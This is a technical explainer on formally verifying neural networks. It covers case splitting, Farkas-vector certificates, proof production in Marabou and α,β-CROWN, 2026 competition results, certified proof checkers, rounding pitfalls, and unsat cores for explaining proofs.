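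When a verifier finds a solution to the linear constraints, it checks whether the solution also satisfies the real ReLUs. If so, the answer is SAT. If not, the verifier picks a unit, splits on its state and tries again in both branches. The procedure always ends, because once every unit has a fixed state there is nothing left to approximate. But each split can double the number of open cases, so n unstable units can lead to 2^n cases. Stable units need no splits, so the difficulty depends more on how many units are unstable over the region than on the size of the network.

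### Avoiding splits with lemmas

A verifier can sometimes use the properties of ReLUs to avoid a split. Query B requires h1 and h2 to each be at least 0.3. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so its output equals its input. The input to h1 is x, so x must be at least 0.3. The input to h2 is -x, so -x must also be at least 0.3, which means x is at most -0.3. No x satisfies both bounds, so the verifier settles the query without a split.

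Researchers call deductions like this bound-tightening lemmas. Isac and colleagues give a similar example in their 2022 paper: if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so an earlier upper bound of 7 on the input can be lowered to 5. Multipliers alone cannot prove this, because the step depends on the shape of the ReLU, not on a linear constraint. The certificate therefore contains a Farkas vector for the lemma's starting bound and the name of the rule the verifier applied. The checking program has a fixed list of permitted rules.

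Query B has two quite different certificates: a tree with two leaves and a single node with two lemmas. A verifier's settings may determine which one it produces.

### Producing proofs in Marabou

In 2022, Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a neural network verifier. They knew of no earlier verifier that backed its UNSAT answers with a certificate. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, the program that first analyzed the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. It combines case splits with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. The modified version builds the proof tree while it searches.

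The simplex algorithm repeatedly adds multiples of one equation to another, so every equation it derives is a weighted sum of the original ones. Isac and colleagues made Marabou store these weights. When a derived equation conflicts with the known limits on the variables, its weights are the Farkas vector.

Marabou's constraints are equations plus a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so its version of the lemma differs slightly. The multipliers may be negative, since an equation stays true whatever we multiply it by. Adding the multiplied equations gives a single equation with zero on the right. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take within the limits, using the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the constraints have no solution.

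The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between -1 and 1. The first unit is f1 = ReLU(x1 - x2), and the output is y = ReLU(-2·f1). The query is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. In the case where both units are active, call the sum entering the second unit b2, which must then be at least 0. Combining the equations gives

-2·x1 + 2·x2 - b2 = 0

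The left side is largest when x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and b2 = 0, where it equals -4 + 2 - 0 = -2. It can never reach zero, so this case is impossible.

The full proof tree in the paper has three leaves, but interval bounds could have settled this query without a split. The difference x1 - x2 is at least 1, so the second unit receives at most -2 and y is always 0. The tree records how the verifier reached its result, which may not be the shortest or most natural way.

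The main engineering problem was justifying tightened bounds without using too much memory. Marabou may tighten the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a run, and many of these changes play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors per variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one that justifies its current upper bound. Whenever Marabou tightens a bound, it rewrites the corresponding vector so that the new bound follows directly from the bounds in force at that point of the tree. For n variables and m equations, memory use grows with n times m and doesn't depend on how many times bounds are tightened. If a variable's lower bound ever exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one vector from the other gives the Farkas vector for the leaf. The lemmas about ReLUs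 don't fit this scheme and need their own entries.

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou with proof production on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, 180 queries in all. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. A separate checking program accepted nearly all of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the resulting proofs. Producing proofs slowed Marabou by only 5.7% on average. But they had turned off the bound-tightening components that did not yet support proof production, so this figure does not include any slowdown from running without them.

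The size of the proofs is a bigger problem than the time. The 113 proofs average about 13,000 leaves each. A Farkas vector has an entry for each equation, and an ACAS Xu network, tiny by current standards, has at least 300 equations, one per unit. That makes roughly four million numbers per proof, though many may be zero, and the lemmas add more. In 2025, Isac and colleagues described the proofs as "extremely large" and blamed the practice of recording every lemma in case it is needed. Large proofs use up the verifier's memory and slow down the checker. Their method for deleting unnecessary lemmas reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, but it does not stop the number of leaves from growing exponentially.

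### Splitting with optimized bounds

Solving the linear constraints exactly at every leaf is precise but slow. The verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, uses CROWN's bounds at the leaves instead. These are less precise, but they can be computed on graphics processors, which handle many cases at once. Its developers describe the method in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, which α,β-CROWN won in 2025.

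The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, called a and b in the example above. The verifier adjusts them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction improves the bound. In the example, it would move a and b toward each other. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point and remain sound.

The β handles the case splits. Consider the branch of Query B in which x ≥ 0, and suppose the verifier has not yet updated the triangle for the second unit. The old upper line is h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2. Over the original region this allows h2 to reach 1, at x = -1, even though this branch excludes that input. Because x is not negative here, we can add any positive multiple of x to the right side and the inequality still holds:

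h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2 + β·x

With β = 1/2, x cancels and h2 is at most 1/2. The number β is a multiplier for the constraint x ≥ 0, which makes it another entry of a Farkas vector. In this example the verifier could have shortened the interval for x instead and found that h2 = 0. But a split on a unit deep inside a network usually doesn't correspond to a simple range of inputs, and the multiplier lets the verifier use the split anyway.

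α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove spurious points without removing real ones. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a commercial solver that works with the on-off switches directly. In 2025 the team added a step called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that it has already shown to be impossible and tightens the intermediate bounds for the rest. On queries about whether a neural network controller keeps a system stable, the team reports that this reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

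### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tested thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 queries (94%), with 1,982 UNSAT and 1,182 SAT answers. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

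The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks. The time limits are per query, and the limit for VGGNet16 is an average.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | UNSAT | SAT | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
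| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The original runs on ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query.

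A network's parameter count doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled every query about it. Those queries range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image, and when a region is small enough, most units are stable. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet more than a third of the queries about them stayed open. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies softmax. The triangle fits neither operation, and its replacements are looser. The share of open queries is also higher because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed the queries that simple CROWN-style bounds could settle.

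The tool ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but we can't tell from this benchmark, because its creators filtered out nearly all the queries for which a counterexample was easy to find. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

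Splitting adds much more on some benchmarks than on others. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, with no case splits. It proved 544 queries UNSAT, a little over a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 that α,β-CROWN did, so splitting was almost unnecessary there, but on ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of 139. The overall comparison is somewhat unfair to simple bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks leave out the queries that such bounds can settle.

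Rewriting a network can make a behavior much harder to prove impossible, even if the network still computes exactly the same function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, includes networks rewritten in this way, with stable units made unstable. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple proved 28 queries UNSAT and α,β-CROWN proved 96.

When splitting fails, the verifier usually times out. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (5%) timed out. For the worst network, 14% did. A timeout leaves the user with no answer, and a longer limit may not help much because the work can double with every extra split.

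The competition's rules don't require proofs for the UNSAT answers counted here. The organizers treat an UNSAT answer as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. The entry SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and an optimization search. Its developer says its UNSAT answers are unsound, yet it received full marks on two benchmarks because none of its answers there turned out to be wrong. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

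### The distance to language models

Frontier language models are far outside this range. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the BEAVER tests described earlier, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and about 900,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their developers replaced layer normalization, a standard component of language models, with a simpler operation. Even with these simplifications, the queries allowed each color value in an image to change by only 1/255 of its full range.

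The safeNLP benchmark is the closest the competition comes to language, with queries about chatbot disclosure and medical safety. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of them, but the networks are small classifiers that take 30 numbers as input. A separate language model turns each sentence into those numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. Each region is a box around the numbers for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases, so a paraphrase missing from that set may fall outside the box.

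Claims about all texts up to some length are also hard to prove because there are so many texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs would, in the worst case, need a number of runs proportional to this. A verifier that can read the weights may do better, but only if the set of prompts has structure it can use, such as a pattern they all follow.

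So far, work on real language models covers small parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that incomplete verifiers can handle larger networks. On a whole language model, though, their bounds would probably be so loose that they would return "unknown" for most queries about behavior.

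## Having the proof checked by a program that does not trust the prover

Neural network verifiers make mistakes. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results from the tool Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The counts include cases where a tool reported that a behavior was possible (SAT) without giving a valid counterexample, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly reported that a behavior was impossible.

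Two of the competition's benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench includes queries with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard search methods. SAT ReLU uses networks built from 100 logic formulas, and its creator knows in advance that half of the queries are SAT and half UNSAT. These benchmarks can expose a faulty verifier, but, like tests of a network, they can't show that its next answer will be right.

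Proving the verifier correct would solve this, but few people think doing so is feasible, because a mature verifier is a large program that runs on several platforms. Checking each of its answers is much easier.

### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea for ordinary software in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. As *BlockCert* (2025) summarizes it, the producer ships a program with a machine-checkable proof that the program obeys a safety policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The policy might forbid reading memory outside the program's own area. The producer has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the host needs only a small checker and doesn't have to trust the producer. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy.

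In neural network verification, the verifier is the producer of the proof, and the consumer is whoever relies on the UNSAT answer. The consumer has to write the query, or at least read it carefully, because a producer could otherwise pick an empty input region and deliver a valid certificate that proves nothing about the network.

*BlockCert* also separates producing a certificate from checking it, but it certifies a different kind of claim. It replaces a block of a transformer with an explicit substitute and attaches a certificate that records how closely the two agree on a set of data. Anyone can recheck those figures from the released files. Unlike an UNSAT certificate, which covers every input in a region, this certificate covers only the inputs in that data.

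### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that could be wrong without the checker noticing. For a neural network certificate, it contains:

- The query. The region and the condition have to express what the consumer actually cares about.
- The network file. Engineers usually convert a trained model to another format before verifying it. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, warn that a converter that records a single run of the model can miss parts that this run did not use.
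- The translation into constraints. Some program has to turn the network and the query into the linear constraints and ReLUs at the root of the proof tree. When Isac and colleagues added proofs to the verifier Marabou in 2022, its preprocessing step still ran before proof production started, so the proofs did not cover it.
- The checker, including its arithmetic and the computer it runs on.
- The deployed system, which has to compute the same function as the network in the proof.

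The search for a proof does not have to be trusted. A verifier can use unstable arithmetic, untested shortcuts or unreviewed code, because the checker will reject a bad certificate. This could matter for tools like Vibecheck, the competition runner-up that two researchers built with an AI coding agent. If it produced certificates, users would not need to know whether the agent's code was correct.

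### Checking a Farkas vector

Gokavarapu checks a Farkas vector by testing the three conditions of Farkas' lemma in order: no multiplier is negative, all the variables cancel, and the total on the right-hand side is below zero. The procedure rejects the certificate at the first failure.

The vector (1, 1, 1) for Query A passes all three tests. If the query were whether y can reach 1 instead of 1.5, the same multipliers would give 0 ≤ 0 and the checker would reject them, correctly, because y = 1 at x = 1. But in general a rejection doesn't show that the behavior can occur, because a different vector might pass.

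The procedure is sound because inequalities stay true when they are multiplied by numbers that aren't negative and when they are added together. Any values that satisfied all the constraints would therefore also satisfy the final line, which is impossible because 0 cannot be at most a negative number. The first condition is necessary because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

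Gokavarapu requires exact fractions throughout, and a small example shows why. Take these constraints:

- a ≤ 10^16
- b ≤ 1
- c ≤ 1
- a + b + c ≥ 10^16 + 2

They can all hold, but only if a, b and c are at their limits. With multipliers of 1, the exact total is 0, so the checker should reject. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 10^16 + 1 and rounds it to 10^16, so adding b's limit and then c's changes nothing. The total is then -2, and a checker using this arithmetic would accept a false proof.

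The verifier itself can still use floating-point numbers to find the multipliers. Suppose that it returns (1.001, 1, 1) for Query A. The variables no longer cancel, and the sum is

0.001·h1 - 0.0005·x ≤ -0.4995

Gokavarapu's procedure would reject this, so the verifier would first have to convert its result to exact fractions that cancel. Marabou's format can tolerate small errors because every variable has a lower and an upper limit. Since h1 is at least 0 and x is at most 1, the left side can't be lower than -0.0005, so the inequality is still impossible. A slightly inaccurate vector can therefore still prove the result, as long as the checker does its arithmetic exactly.

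Gokavarapu also gives a check for bounds that a verifier derives along the way, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 1 in the small network. For these, the multipliers have to reproduce the bound instead of cancelling everything. The paper lists theorems, algorithms and small worked examples as its contributions, but no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well the method works on the output of real verifiers.

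### Checking a proof tree

Isac and colleagues describe the check for a whole tree. Starting at the root, the checker does the following:

1. It compares the constraints at the root with the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover every possibility, such as a ReLU in the query being active or inactive.
3. It adds the constraints of each branch to those it has collected on the way down.
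4. It checks that every lemma follows from one of the permitted rules.
5. At each leaf, it checks the Farkas vector against the constraints collected on that path.

The second step is easy to overlook. Suppose the query is whether y can be 0.05 or less in the small network. It can, since y = 0 at x = 0. But a false proof could split the region into x ≤ -0.1 and x ≥ 0.1. In both branches y is at least 0.1, so both leaves contain a valid contradiction. The proof's only error is that it omits the inputs between -0.1 and 0.1.

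Checking usually takes much less computation than searching because the checker makes no choices. The verifier had to select which units to split, tighten thousands of bounds and solve a set of linear constraints in each case, often with no way to tell in advance which steps would be useful. The checker computes one weighted sum per leaf, plus a little work for the splits and lemmas. It also never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

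The checker has to visit every leaf, so a proof of exponential size takes exponential time to check. On the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, checking was faster than solving but took a substantial fraction of the time. The unneeded lemmas that Isac and colleagues found in stored proofs make checking slower.

In the ACAS Xu test, the checker rejected 77 leaves, which belonged to 16 of the 113 proofs. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each one contradictory in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers had been right, but some of its proofs were wrong. A user can repair such a proof by replacing only the rejected leaves.

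### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic and has no proof of correctness. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a replacement, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same language. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers.

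Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints and ReLUs at its root have no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, the Farkas vector rules out a solution. At a split, any solution for the parent must also solve one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none either. The gap in the false proof above can't arise when the checker splits on a variable, because the certificate contains only the variable and the value to split at, and the checker works out both branches itself.

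The researchers did not prove that the checker accepts every valid certificate. This does not make it less safe, since wrongly rejecting a proof only causes inconvenience. They assume that Imandra works correctly and that the constraints at the root describe the right network.

They tested the checker on two groups of networks, using queries that Marabou could solve quickly, with proofs smaller than 5 MB. The times in the table are averages per query.

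| Task | ReLU units | Proofs checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The C++ checker was about 190 to 1,800 times faster than the search, as expected, but the Imandra checker took more than four times as long as the search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing numbers in simple lists, and they think better data structures could make the checker considerably faster.

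Waiting 25 seconds is no problem for someone who checks a network once before release. Scale is a bigger problem, because the largest network in this test had 137 ReLUs, far fewer than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle. The test also ran with Marabou's ReLU lemmas turned off. Only one of the previous section's two certificates for Query B, the tree with two leaves, fits this restricted format.

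A theorem prover could also use a checked result inside a larger proof, such as a proof that a vehicle with a neural controller stays on the road. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) discusses this for Vehicle, a tool that links network verifiers to theorem provers. In May 2026, it was still a plan to import a verifier's proof so that the prover Isabelle could check the whole argument itself.

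### Checking bounds against a definition of the network

The Imandra theorem starts from a list of constraints but does not show that they describe the trained network. George and colleagues present TorchLean, a framework intended to close this gap. It works inside Lean, a theorem prover in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. The user defines a network as a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates.

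An outside solver such as α,β-CROWN can supply the certificate. The certificate lists an interval for each unit, linear bounds, the slopes of the lower lines and, for any case splits, which ReLUs are active. TorchLean repeats the calculation for each operation and accepts the certificate only if the supplied bounds agree with its own rules. The researchers have proved that TorchLean's interval propagation is sound. Their proofs for linear bounds don't yet cover every operation, and they are still working to reproduce all of α,β-CROWN's search inside Lean.

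TorchLean's evaluation used 30 queries about networks that recognize handwritten digits. Interval bounds proved none of them safe, and linear bounds computed in Lean proved 6. An outside solver proved 13 in about 8 seconds, less time than Lean needed for its 6. The additional results count as TorchLean results only once Lean has checked the solver's bounds.

Even the 6 results in Lean depend on the compiled code that did the arithmetic and on the processor's rounding. For speed, this test used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot check. The Imandra checker gives a stronger guarantee in this respect, although it handles fewer kinds of network.

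TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that Lean can reason about, but it runs extremely slowly. One step in refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times the 0.015 seconds it took in Python. That step was a search, not a certificate check, and checks can be very quick when the network is simple. For a digit classifier with no hidden layers, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 images against small changes, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image.

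### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to reduce the computation needed for checking is to prove the claim for a simpler network. This technique is called abstraction, and it normally produces no certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for such a certificate.

In the small network, we could delete h2 and keep only the fact that it lies between 0 and 1. The output y is then h1 plus some unknown number in that interval. Since h1 is at most 1, y cannot exceed 2, which proves that y never reaches 2.5. This bound is not enough for Query A, so the verifier would have to put h2 back and try again.

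The first part of the certificate proves that the smaller network can produce every output of the original, and possibly more. The second proves that none of the smaller network's outputs meets the unwanted condition. Marabou can already produce the second part if it treats the unknown number as an extra input. For the first part, Elboher and colleagues give rules that follow the method of CORA, a verifier that merges units with similar bounds. The checker receives both networks and confirms, layer by layer, that the intervals account for everything CORA removed. It does not have to work out which units to merge.

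The researchers expect this to produce much shorter proofs, which is plausible because a network with fewer units usually needs fewer case splits. But they had not yet implemented or measured it. The checker would also have to verify the merging step in addition to the usual tree, since a mistake in merging would make the second part of the proof irrelevant to the original network.

### When the deployed network is a different function

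Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round them. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard (2020), who exploited rounding errors to refute claims that verified networks were robust.

Because of rounding, a property proved over the real numbers can be false when the network runs on a computer, even if the network is tiny. Suppose a network computes (x + 10^8) - 10^8, and the query is whether the output can be 0.25 or less when x is between 0.5 and 1. Over the real numbers the output is x, so the query is UNSAT. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 10^8 to 10^8 and outputs 0, which satisfies the query. If the program instead computed x + (10^8 - 10^8), the output would be x, as the proof assumes.

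The order of operations is hard to control on graphics processors. George and colleagues note that parallel sums may add their terms in an order that varies between runs, that numerical libraries choose between several implementations, and that fast versions of attention rearrange the calculation. TorchLean therefore explicitly assumes that the graphics code agrees with its formal model, which engineers may test but have not proved. The same paper cites Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued model but unsound for the deployed one.

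Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, changes the network itself. Suppose y = 0.74·h1 + 0.74·h2, with x still between -1 and 1. The highest possible output is 0.74, so the query "can y reach 0.75?" is UNSAT. If an engineer rounds the weights to the nearest quarter, both become 0.75 and y reaches 0.75 at x = 1. The certificate is still valid for the old weights, but the company no longer uses them. A checker can catch this only if it reads the deployed weights.

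The competition organizers face the same problem when they judge counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In the original small network, for example, y never exceeds 1, so it cannot reach 1.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1 would pass as a counterexample. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the query exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool is not penalized, but its answer doesn't count against tools that answered UNSAT. The organizers also run every counterexample with the same version of the same software, so their decisions are reproducible. That software rounds too, so a borderline case might come out differently elsewhere.

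With a safety margin, a proof's conclusion can still hold despite these differences. In Query A, the true maximum is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the conclusion holds for any deployed version whose output differs from the exact one by less than 0.5. With a threshold of 1.00005, the difference would have to stay below 0.00005. TorchLean includes theorems about how rounding errors build up from one operation to the next, which could be used to bound this difference.

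## Extracting the part of the proof that does the work

A valid proof can contain much that its conclusion does not need. Marabou's proofs about the ACAS Xu networks average about 13,000 leaves, and an engineer who wants to know what prevents the unwanted advice has to find the constraints that matter among them. Computer scientists do this with unsat cores, which are subsets of a query's constraints that are already contradictory. A core is minimal if removing any one constraint ends the contradiction. According to the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a minimal core is the common definition of an explanation for why a logical formula has no solution.

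### Finding a minimal core

The simplest method is deletion:

1. Start with all the constraints.
2. Remove one and run the verifier on the rest.
3. If the answer is still UNSAT, leave the constraint out for good. If it is SAT, put the constraint back.
4. Repeat until every constraint has had its turn.

One pass is enough. Removing more constraints never makes a contradiction easier to reach, so a constraint that the proof needed early in the pass is still needed at the end.

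Query A is whether y = h1 + h2 can reach 1.5 when x is between -1 and 1. To find its core, we split each ReLU into a lower side (h1 is at least 0 and at least x) and an upper side (h1 is at most the larger of 0 and x). We keep the sum and the threshold fixed.

| Constraint removed | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ -1 | SAT: x = -1.5 gives y = 1.5 | keep |
| x ≤ 1 | SAT: x = 1.5 gives y = 1.5 | keep |
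| lower side of the first ReLU | UNSAT | drop |
| upper side of the first ReLU | SAT: h1 can now be 1.5 | keep |
| lower side of the second ReLU | UNSAT | drop |
| upper side of the second ReLU | SAT: h2 can now be 1.5 | keep |

The core consists of both input bounds and both upper sides. Within the region, they give the upper lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2 from the earlier proof, so the upper bound on one unit rises as the bound on the other falls. Because the core does not use the lower sides, the argument also covers any other activation function that never exceeds the ReLU, which is more than the query required.

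For Query B, whether h1 and h2 can both be at least 0.3, deletion removes the input bounds as well. Only the two upper sides remain, and they require x to be positive for h1 and negative for h2. The engineer learns that the answer holds for every number x, not just those in the region. A core can also reveal a vacuous query. If a typing error makes the region empty, the core contains only the conflicting input bounds and no part of the network.

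Deletion takes one verifier call per constraint. Query A needed six calls, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs with two sides each, so it would need at least 600, and each call can be as hard as the original query. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes a faster option, which is to use the core that many solvers can report with very little extra computation. The core is the set of constraints the solver used in its proof. For a single Farkas vector, these are the constraints with nonzero multipliers. The core is contradictory but may not be minimal.

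### Several cores for one query

Suppose somebody asks whether h1 and h2 can both be at least 1.5. The answer is UNSAT, and the query has three minimal cores:

- x ≤ 1 and the upper side of the first ReLU, because h1 never exceeds 1
- x ≥ -1 and the upper side of the second ReLU, because h2 never exceeds 1
- the upper sides of both ReLUs, because the two units are never active together

Each of these is a correct and complete reason, and no constraint appears in all three. The core that deletion returns depends on the order of removal. If it tries removing the input bounds first, it drops both and ends with the two upper sides. If it starts with the upper side of the first ReLU, it ends with the reason about h2. An engineer who saw only one of these reasons might easily take it for the only one.

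Choosing the smallest core doesn't help here, since all three have two members, and finding a smallest core takes a lot of computation in general. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows that, for a closely related problem, finding a minimal set takes a number of solver calls proportional to the number of constraints, while finding a smallest one can take exponentially many.

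*Machine Reasoning Explainability* describes minimal correction sets, which are minimal sets of constraints whose removal makes the query satisfiable, and so makes the behavior possible. In this example, removing one constraint is never enough. It takes removing both upper sides, or the upper side of one unit and the input bound that limits the other. For a safety engineer, this may be more useful than any one core, because it shows that the impossibility does not depend on a single constraint. In Query A, by contrast, removing any one of the four constraints makes the behavior possible.

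### Cores over proof steps

The same idea applies to the steps of a proof, including the lemmas that Marabou records in case they are useful later. Isac and colleagues' 2025 method deletes unnecessary lemmas by working backwards from the contradiction at a leaf. It keeps each lemma that supplied a bound used by the Farkas vector at that leaf, then checks that lemma's own proof in the same way. It deletes every lemma it doesn't reach.

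Some lemmas that the proof uses are still unnecessary. A leaf's weighted sum only has to stay below zero, so if its largest possible value is -2, the proof has 2 to spare. The method computes each lemma's contribution by multiplying its weight by the amount it tightened the original bound. It then removes lemmas, starting with the smallest contribution, until it has used up the spare amount. In the paper's toy network from the first section, the verifier derived two lemmas. The contradiction never used one, and the other contributed 1, which is less than the 2 to spare. The method therefore removes both, and the remaining proof relies on the fact that ReLU values are not negative.

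Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves the fewest possible lemmas for each Farkas vector considered separately. The whole proof may still be larger than necessary, because two leaves might each keep a different lemma when they could have shared one. A variant therefore tries to remove the lemmas with the most dependencies first, but it gave similar results on most benchmarks.

Across six benchmarks, proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. On ACAS Xu, the average proof went from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000, and the time to check it fell from 66 seconds to 8. Tracing dependencies accounted for nearly all of this reduction and also saved memory. Ordinary Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT, while the version that traced dependencies never ran out and proved 107 UNSAT.

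Going from 302,000 vectors to 53,000 helps the checker a lot, but 53,000 is still too many for a person to read. The cores of individual cases are much easier to understand. Suppose a verifier assumes that units 3, 8 and 20 are all active and derives a contradiction. If the proof uses only the assumptions about units 3 and 20, those two can never be active together anywhere in the region, so the verifier can skip every other case that combines them. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that learns such facts from its own UNSAT proofs and attaches a minimized proof to each fact. It learns them to run faster, but each fact is also a short statement about what the network cannot do. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed an independent checker. In the one case where PICID gave a wrong answer, its proof helped identify the steps that might have caused the error.

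### Cores over neurons

Many people would rather have an explanation in terms of neurons than inequalities. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) looks for the neurons that a robustness proof depends on. A robustness proof shows that no small change to an image alters the class the network assigns to it. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, the verifier has already computed an interval containing every value the neuron can take under these small changes. The paper calls this interval a proof feature.

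To prune a proof feature, they set the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. A set of features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove the property after pruning all the others. With 1,000 neurons there are 2^1000 possible sets, so their algorithm, SuPFEx, looks for a small sufficient set, not necessarily the smallest. It ranks the neurons by the largest effect each could have on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's. This effect is the size of the neuron's weight in the margin times the largest absolute value in its interval. SuPFEx then proceeds by halves:

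1. It takes the higher-ranked half of the undecided neurons and asks the verifier whether these, together with the neurons already kept, are sufficient.
2. If they are, it prunes the lower half and continues with the upper one.
3. If they are not, it keeps the whole upper half and continues with the lower one.

For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten verifier calls, while deletion would take 1,000. The researchers tried 500 images per network and applied SuPFEx when the verifier DeepZ found a proof. The table gives the number of neurons before the last layer and the average number SuPFEx kept, for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

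| Training method | MNIST: neurons | Kept | CIFAR-10: neurons | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 | 2.2 | 100 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1,000 | 5.6 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial and certified (COLT) | 250 | 7.4 | 250 | 9.1 |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | 128 | 5.8 | 256 | 5.3 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, while certified training rewards the network for being easy to verify.

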